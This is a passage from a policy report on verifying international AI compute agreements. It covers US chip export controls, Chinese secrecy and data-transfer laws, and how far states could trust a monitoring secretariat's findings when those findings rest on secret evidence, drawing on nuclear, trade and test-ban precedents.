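Exporters now need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 H100s running at full speed. At half speed, that many chips would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule allows a slow run at the lowest threshold discussed earlier without a licence,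 but not a frontier run.

The rule will also generate data that a monitor would want. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. But these records are for American enforcement, and a secretariat would need separate permission to see them.

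The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The department had also supported a bill, still a proposal in mid-November, to extend its authority over remote access. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

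No American law yet requires AI chips to report their location. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). A committee version from March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a way to detect smuggling. The department could choose location signals, periodic audits or another method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive.

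Even a good chip-tracking system might not satisfy a treaty partner. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Beijing would probably object to a chip inventory that relied on signals designed to enforce American export controls.

### Four records under those rules

Nobody has asked the Commerce Department to rule on records for a monitoring store, so the following answers are a reading of the rules:

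| Record | Licence needed to share it with China? | Where the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Probably not | Little; the figure does not explain how to build or run anything |
| Network design of a cluster | Probably, if someone could build from it | Whether a whole cluster counts as a listed product |
| Training log | Probably not for times and readings | Whether settings and repair notes amount to instructions |
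| Model weights | Probably not, since November 2026 | Whether weights are software or technology; who may receive them |

The network design is the hardest case. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology* lists integration and assembly among the stages of "production", which suggests that detailed plans for combining listed servers into one machine could need a licence. But if the plans describe only how to connect finished products, a lawyer could argue that they are not required to produce those products. Stating only that the cluster has three network layers would be safer, particularly since the rules exempt non-proprietary system descriptions.

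Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination. The November rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with a narrower list of countries, so a developer could probably send the design to Austria without a licence, but sending it on to China would require one. If the secretariat gave every member state a copy, the licence requirement would be hard to avoid.

The Commerce Department has traditionally read controls on "use" technology narrowly, as covering only information that spans all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A training log mostly records what happened, and a list of job times and power readings would not meet that test. The rules also exempt "telemetry data", but the exemption takes its definition from the aerospace part of the control list, so it may not cover such readings.

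No licence requirement now applies specifically to the weights of closed models, which seems odd given their value, but wider restrictions on certain recipients remain. For example, the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of restricted organisations in March 2025, so an expert working there would probably need a licence to receive unpublished weights.

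Congress or the Commerce Department could also restore an export control on model weights. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. In any case, checking a compliance claim about training compute almost never requires the weights to leave the developer's building.

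Records from military clusters would fall under stricter rules. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and separate laws govern classified information, so a lack of objection from the Commerce Department would not be enough for a developer to release a military training log.

### China's overlapping laws

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets about economic development and science as well as defence. The government body responsible for a piece of information normally decides whether it is secret, and the secrecy authorities settle unclear cases. The law allows officials to share a secret with a foreign party if they get approval and sign a confidentiality agreement.

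China's criminal law goes further and makes it a crime to unlawfully supply state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations. The country's highest court has interpreted intelligence to include unpublished matters that affect national security or interests, even if they are not classified. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life in prison, or potentially the death penalty where the harm is particularly grave. An engineer asked to send a chip inventory abroad would therefore want a written government order first.

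The Data Security Law of 2021 adds categories based on the harm a leak could do. "Important data" is information whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and "core data" gets stronger protection. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. Under rules from 2024, it does not have to apply for one unless the authorities have told it that its data is important or have publicly listed that kind of data. Companies now have more certainty than in 2021, but a new notice could require them to apply at any time.

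Article 36 of the same law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. A treaty secretariat is technically neither, but its inspectors would be checking for violations, so a cautious company would seek approval before answering their questions.

For the four records, the ownership and scale of the computing would probably matter more than the type of data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published the number of chip-hours it used to train one of its models, a description of its network, and many of its models' weights. Similar records from another commercial developer might therefore cause little trouble, though this is less certain for unpublished logs. The same records from a military laboratory would almost certainly be secret. A complete national chip inventory could be sensitive even if each company's figure were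 harmless alone, because it would show how much computing China had obtained despite American controls.

China also has a version of the deemed export. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers transfers of controlled items, including technical data, from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. A separate list restricts exports of certain technologies. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list, which complicated the proposed sale of TikTok's American business. A training log containing restricted code could need a licence for that reason alone.

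### When the ship signals disappeared

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, mainly to avoid collisions. Coastal receivers pick up the signals, and companies pool them into worldwide maps that traders use to follow cargo. In November 2021 the shipping-data company VesselsValue found that the number of ships sending signals from China had fallen by nearly 90 per cent in about three weeks.

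The fall coincided with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November, two months after the Data Security Law. Neither law singles out ship positions. The most likely explanation is that Chinese suppliers stopped selling the data abroad because they were unsure whether they were still allowed to. Security officials also reportedly ordered the removal of some coastal receivers, so the privacy law may not have caused the whole fall.

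Satellites still received some signals, but reception was poor in crowded ports, where too many ships transmit at once. If Chinese companies stopped reporting to a monitoring store, its operators would likewise have to fall back on satellite images.

In this case, the feed shrank even though no one announced a decision to leave an international arrangement. A company that faces a heavy penalty for sharing too much, but none for sharing too little, will tend to withhold data. An AI agreement would have to require companies to send the reports and protect them from punishment at home for doing so.

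### A staff with many passports

Suppose ten countries each send records to the secretariat and provide one analyst. Each analyst could then read files from nine other countries, which makes 90 pairings of analyst and foreign file, and each could raise a different legal question. An American file that a French analyst can lawfully see might need a licence before a Chinese analyst could see it, and the American analyst might need Beijing's approval to read a Chinese file.

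US export controls may be less of an obstacle for AI chip technology than for other technology. A 2023 rule exempted deemed exports, and the equivalent releases abroad, from the special licence requirements for advanced chips. If that exemption survived the November changes, a Chinese analyst could read the network design at the secretariat but could not send it to Beijing. For other controlled technology, the rules allow some foreign organisations to share files with permanent employees they have screened, but treat close contacts in China, which most Chinese analysts would have, as a sign of risk.

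Legal immunity does not settle these disputes, as the UN patent agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), found in 2012. WIPO had supplied computers to patent offices in North Korea and Iran as part of its normal technical assistance. An American bank blocked a payment for the computers for North Korea, and members of Congress began an investigation.

WIPO argued that US law did not bind it because it is an international organisation, and the UN committee overseeing sanctions on North Korea found no violation of the UN's rules. Outside reviewers still criticised WIPO for assuming that its members would approve. WIPO stopped supplying computer hardware under its assistance programmes.

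WIPO's dispute was about equipment, so it is more relevant to shipping sealed machines than to sharing records. But an AI secretariat would similarly depend on banks, cloud providers and chip makers that must obey national law. The developer sending the data would have no immunity either.

### Ways to make the sharing lawful

| Solution | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty exemption | Binds every member and is hard to withdraw | Needs legal changes in many countries |
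| General licence | One approval covers a whole class of records and readers | The government that granted it can narrow or revoke it |
| National pre-screening | Each state can remove its own secrets | Slow, and a state can hide a violation |
| Only computed answers leave the country | The answer is unlikely to be a controlled item | Inputs may be false, and the equipment may need licences |

US export rules already exempt equipment and other items that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates need for official verification. An AI agreement could add a similar exemption, also specifying which records could be shared and who could read them. China's Data Security Law requires officials to follow the country's treaties when they handle foreign requests for data, so a treaty that named the secretariat would help in China too.

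A general licence would be quicker to arrange. The Commerce Department could, for example, authorise developers to send declared totals, dates and summary logs to approved analysts of any nationality. But the department announced it would withdraw its AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, so other states might hesitate to rely on permission that one administration could cancel.

The United States could also use its chip export licences to require buyers to report their chip counts to the monitoring store. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how officials review some sales to China, already includes a condition that the buyer screen out unauthorised remote users. A reporting condition would cover only buyers of American chips, and China would probably see it as another American control.

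Case-by-case screening would be much too slow for warnings. American officials have up to 90 days to decide a licence application or send it to the president, and a Chinese security assessment normally takes up to 45 working days, or nine weeks. A frontier training run could be more than half finished before either review ends. Case-by-case screening makes more sense for unusual files, such as a network diagram that the technical panel wants to read once, as long as a refusal counts as an unresolved case.

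Sending only an answer, such as "below 10²⁶ FLOP", avoids most of these problems because it doesn't explain how to build a chip. Secret shares, the random-looking pieces of data used to compute joint totals, are a less certain case. If the original data were controlled, it is unclear whether sending one share abroad would count as exporting them, since a single share is meaningless on its own. The two governments would have to settle this in writing before their servers exchanged anything.

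The most workable agreement would probably exempt a short list of routine records and use computed answers for anything more sensitive. A general licence could cover trials until the exemption took effect. But the current talks between Washington and Beijing do not seem to be heading toward such an agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in September 2026 that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press.

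Countries can agree more easily on a channel for incident alerts if they leave export controls out. The controls would be harder to leave out of an agreement on a monitoring store, because a checking room in Beijing that used advanced American chips would need an export licence before it could verify anything.

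## Can findings based on secret data be trusted?

Suppose the law allows the data sharing, and the secretariat announces that a state has carried out an undeclared training run. Under the access tiers described earlier, most member states would learn that the state had failed the check but would not see the records behind the finding. They would have to decide whether to believe the finding, and perhaps whether to impose sanctions.

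One view is that secrecy is necessary because states and companies will share what they know only if it goes no further. If everyone could see all the pooled data, the pool would soon contain nothing useful. On this view, a finding that members have to take on trust is still better than no finding.

The opposing view is that a finding based on secret data does not settle disputes. Governments will accept it if they like the result and call it a fabrication if they don't, much as they would without a secretariat. Secrecy also favours powerful governments, because a government with good intelligence services can choose which violations the secretariat hears about.

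### How secrecy could produce more evidence

Two political scientists, Carnegie and Carson (2020), make the fullest case for secrecy in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government would gain from revealing a violation but would be harmed if everyone learned the details. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see, and their side went back to remove and scatter the evidence.

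Companies' secrets create the same problem. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to provide its shipyards' input costs because competitors might use them. The European Union could not tell whether the figures were commercially sensitive or incriminating.

A government could announce its conclusion without the details, but others would suspect they were being manipulated. It could share the details with only its closest allies, but they may not have enough votes. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that trusts Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

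A third option is for an international organisation to receive the details in secret, compare them with other evidence and publish only its conclusion. This works if the organisation can keep secrets and has a reputation for unbiased technical judgement. An American agency with a source inside a Chinese cloud company could then report an undeclared run without exposing the source to every member state.

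Publicity itself can also do harm. Carnegie and Carson argue in an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules by showing how common cheating is and making each violation look more threatening. A secretariat that announced ten small undeclared runs might persuade other states that everybody cheats. But the same argument could be used to excuse hiding a powerful member's violations.

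### What happened when organisations changed their rules

Carnegie and Carson report in their published introduction that almost half of the 106 international organisations they sampled had some process for handling sensitive information. For example, the International Monetary Fund has three levels of classification for sensitive banking documents. This shows that governments often want secrecy, but it doesn't show that secrecy works.

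Carnegie and Carson tested the effect of confidentiality rules by comparing four fields before and after an organisation changed them. The nuclear case is the closest to an AI agreement. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA began accepting intelligence about its members as well as checking their declarations. The chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* finds that better protection for this intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

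However, the Cold War ended at about the same time, and the Additional Protocol later gave inspectors access to more places. Either change could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. The measurements are also difficult because researchers can count only the secret disclosures that became known, and outsiders often suspect a facility because of intelligence.

The trade evidence is somewhat easier to interpret. According to the trade chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, governments gave the World Trade Organization (WTO) more sensitive data after it introduced better safeguards, and trade cooperation improved in the industries where such data matters. General growth in world trade would not explain why those industries in particular benefited.

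The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held more closed hearings and gave governments new assurances about protecting their secrets. The United States, which had been withholding intelligence, then supplied material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. But it had other reasons to help, since NATO was bombing Serbia when the tribunal indicted Milošević in 1999.

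Leaks and a crisis of legitimacy led the World Bank's centre for arbitrating investment disputes to weaken its confidentiality rules. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs, summarises the finding that greater openness about disputes can make an organisation less able to uphold its rules. The crisis of legitimacy could also have made the centre less able to uphold its rules.

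Together, the four cases are reasonable evidence that secrecy encourages disclosure. They are much less useful for estimating how many more chip inventories a monitoring store would receive if it improved its security. The review also points out that the book does not settle which confidentiality systems work best or what they cost.

The evidence is weaker for AI. The theory explains why a state might report a rival or clear its own name, but Carnegie and Carson expect a state to withhold anything that incriminates itself or a friend. A monitoring store would depend mainly on states' records about themselves, and promising secrecy would not make a cheating state hand over the incriminating ones.

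The other difference is who might break in. Carnegie and Carson found that organisations such as the IAEA and the WTO protect secrets surprisingly well, although their book came out before the IAEA accused Iran of collecting its confidential documents. One official told them that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems, but he still thought the protection worthwhile because it kept out everyone else. In an AI agreement, those few states would include the ones contributors fear most.

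### What equal access achieves

The test-ban organisation takes the opposite approach, since any signatory can check its analysis against the raw recordings.

Open data can be used to clear a state as well as to accuse it. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. A Russian statement alone would probably not have persuaded them otherwise, but seismologists in several countries examined the recordings and placed the event under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. By November a panel of experts advising the CIA had agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion.

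The network's detection of the six North Korean tests is a weaker example of this benefit, because North Korea announced them all. The harder cases would be small explosions that a government denied.

In those cases, equal access to data would not give every state an equal ability to judge it. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that states differ in how well they can analyse the recordings, and that the signals may conflict. Some states also have their own satellites and sensors but may be unwilling to share what these show, and if they do share it, others may not understand or trust it.

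During the treaty negotiations, some states argued that evidence from national satellites and sensors should not count towards a request for an on-site inspection, but the final treaty lets states use it. Once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection, so an accuser with secret evidence would have to persuade countries that could not see all of it. Even the most open monitoring system would therefore rely partly on trust when the shared data was ambiguous.

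### The documents Iran could not examine

The IAEA's confidentiality rules prevent other members from repeating its analysis. Intelligence adds evidence that even the accused state may not see.

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that had reportedly come from an Iranian laptop. The documents appeared to describe work on a uranium compound, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. A 2007 work plan promised Iran access to the documents the IAEA held, but the countries that had supplied the intelligence restricted what the agency could hand over. Iran complained that it could not answer accusations based on papers it was not allowed to examine properly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, urged the suppliers to let him share more.

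Iran's complaint had some merit, because intelligence documents can be fake. In 2003 the IAEA had found that letters supposedly showing Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. But a guilty state would have made the same complaint, and complete copies might have helped Iran identify whoever had leaked the documents.

In 2011 the IAEA reported that more than ten states had supplied information about Iran's nuclear work. The agency compared this information with its own findings and judged it credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. Iran continued to deny that it had ever sought nuclear weapons.

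Leaks to the press made the evidence look less reliable. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that was allegedly Iranian and came from an unnamed country, and physicists soon pointed out a large numerical error in it. LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility* reported a warning by the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs about the IAEA's use of such material.

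Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing controversial but essential. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and check. He notes that arms control agreements generally permit the practice.

A later episode supports his argument. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material in a warehouse in Tehran. IAEA inspectors took their own samples there the following year and found traces of processed uranium. This gave other governments evidence that did not depend on Israel's word.

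The choice of targets is harder to defend than the evidence against any one of them. According to Ethics & International Affairs, the United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, which has led the agency to look harder at Iran and less hard at American allies such as Pakistan. (Part of the difference may be legal, since Pakistan never joined the treaty that requires Iran to accept inspections of all its nuclear material.)

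An AI secretariat could have the same problem even if every finding were true. Suppose two rival blocs each carry out ten undeclared runs, and the secretariat's own checks catch two in each bloc. If the first bloc's spies then supply good evidence of five more runs by the second, the public record will show two violations by the first bloc and seven by the second. The record would wrongly suggest that the second bloc had committed more violations, even though the secretariat had analysed all the evidence fairly.

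### States without frontier laboratories

Most countries would be like the IAEA members that neither supplied the intelligence nor saw it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, reported that many members had been "out of the loop" while the agency redesigned its inspections to use many more sources of information. It warned that what some members called an "information deficit" could delay the changes indefinitely. In 2012, Russia and several other states demanded an explanation of the new approach.

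Under the access tiers in the earlier example, a country without a frontier developer would learn who had carried out each declared run, roughly how large it was and whether it had passed. That is more than most governments know now, but the agreement might also require the country to open its data centres to inspectors, stop selling computing to a violator or vote for sanctions. A government loses little by accepting a false warning, but it could lose a great deal if it shut down a large data centre because of a false finding.

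A little distrust makes a finding much less persuasive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has cheated, and that the secretariat catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states. If the government trusts the secretariat completely, an accusation should raise its estimate to 64 per cent. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a great power controls the secretariat and would have it accuse the state whether or not it had cheated, its estimate should rise to only 28 per cent.

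Outsiders also have reason to fear private deals. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (Kucik and Pelc, 2015) examined trade after WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011. When the two sides settled in private, the complaining country gained disproportionately more trade than other members. This advantage disappeared when a ruling made the facts public, and it shrank significantly when other countries joined the talks as third parties.

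The study is about secret bargaining, not secret evidence, and the disputes that countries settle differ from those they don't. Kucik and Pelc allowed for some of these differences, such as whether a dispute mainly concerned two countries. An AI agreement would create a similar temptation, because the United States and China could quietly agree to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the rules against everyone else.

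Letting outsiders attend the talks would help, but it could make agreement harder. Kucik and Pelc cite research that found the odds of a WTO settlement fell by more than half when third parties were present. They argue that the main problem is secret outcomes, not private talks. An AI agreement could therefore allow private discussions of a suspected violation but require the secretariat to tell all members how each case ended.

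### Five compromises

| Compromise | What it reveals | Whom it would convince |
|---|---|---|
| Public conclusion with stated uncertainty | The result and how likely it is to be wrong | Governments that already trust the secretariat |
| Jointly cleared panel | The raw evidence, to a few people | Governments that helped choose the panel |
| Disclosure to the accused state | Some of what its rivals know | Undecided governments that want a fair process |
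| Independent repetition | The evidence, to a second team | Governments that trust the second team |
| Automatic release after a set time | Most of the evidence, eventually | Researchers and later governments |

These entries are judgements, and an agreement could combine several of the compromises.

The secretariat could easily and honestly state its uncertainty, for example by saying that it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But opponents of an agreement can exploit this admission. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, recalls that critics of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real, but the critics assumed that it would be easy. A published figure for missed runs could also help a cheat if it showed which kinds of run the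 secretariat was likely to miss.

Daley proposes that a panel cleared by the governments, or jointly trusted, assess the most sensitive ways of cheating. The panel would publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty but keep its methods secret. The parties would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test, disclose who funded the work, and have independent teams repeat it. Daley accepts that this would fail if the parties did not trust the panel to protect their information or describe the results fairly.

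The same design could work for accusations against particular states. A panel containing only American and Chinese experts might satisfy those two governments, but it would give the rest of the world no more reason to believe the findings. Adding members elected by the other states would make the findings more credible to those states. However, more people would then be able to leak the evidence, and the two powers could refuse to clear the new members.

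An accused state needs at least a summary of the evidence so that it can point out any innocent explanation. Under the test-ban treaty, one state could ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the other would have to answer within 48 hours. Chalmers and Wingo warn that a formal request can become a public performance, and argue that governments build confidence more easily in private. A secretariat could first ask the state about a month of unexplained electricity use without saying who had noticed it.

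Courts may insist that people sanctioned over secret evidence get a chance to answer it. The UN Security Council listed people as supporters of al-Qaeda, sometimes because of secret intelligence, and UN members had to freeze their assets. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, partly because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such cases. A developer facing sanctions over a finding based on secret data could bring a similar challenge.

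British courts sometimes use a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the accused. After seeing it, the lawyer normally cannot discuss it with the accused, and so may never hear an innocent explanation for it. Under an AI agreement, an accused state could choose a cleared expert from a third country, but the state that supplied the intelligence would have to trust that expert too.

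Having a second team repeat the analysis independently would probably do the most to persuade a doubtful government. In the earlier calculation, distrust left the government's estimate at 28 per cent. If a second team that it fully trusted, and that was as accurate as the secretariat, reached the same conclusion, the estimate should rise to 86 per cent. But the same forged records would mislead both teams, so the second team would also have to check where the evidence came from.

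Governments would more easily trust a second team whose methods they had helped develop. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that negotiators later used in the test-ban system. AI monitoring would need much shorter rounds of testing. Experts from countries without frontier laboratories could take part, since tests on invented data would expose no secrets.

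Automatic release of the data after a delay would come too late to inform a vote on sanctions, though it could discourage a secretariat from exaggerating. The delay would protect a training record much better than an informant's name, so the rule would need exceptions, and governments would be tempted to use them to withhold embarrassing evidence as well.

### Letting secret evidence start a case but not finish it

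The warehouse in Tehran suggests that a secretariat could use secret intelligence to choose where to inspect, then base its public finding on evidence its own staff had collected. That way, nobody would have to take the intelligence on trust. Carnegie and Carson note that an organisation with monitoring powers can often fill gaps in the evidence this way without sharing the original tip.

A tip about an undeclared training run might lead inspectors to compare a data centre's power readings with its declared jobs, or to ask for a check on a sealed machine. The secretariat could publish the result and let the panel examine the records without revealing the source. A false tip would waste an inspection but would not be enough to convict anyone.

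The method would work less well for AI than for nuclear material. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years after it has been cleaned, but an operator can erase a training run's files and use the chips for something else the same day. Unless the data centre had already been sending out hashes or power readings that it could not change later, the inspectors might find nothing, and the secretariat would have a tip that it could not prove or publish.
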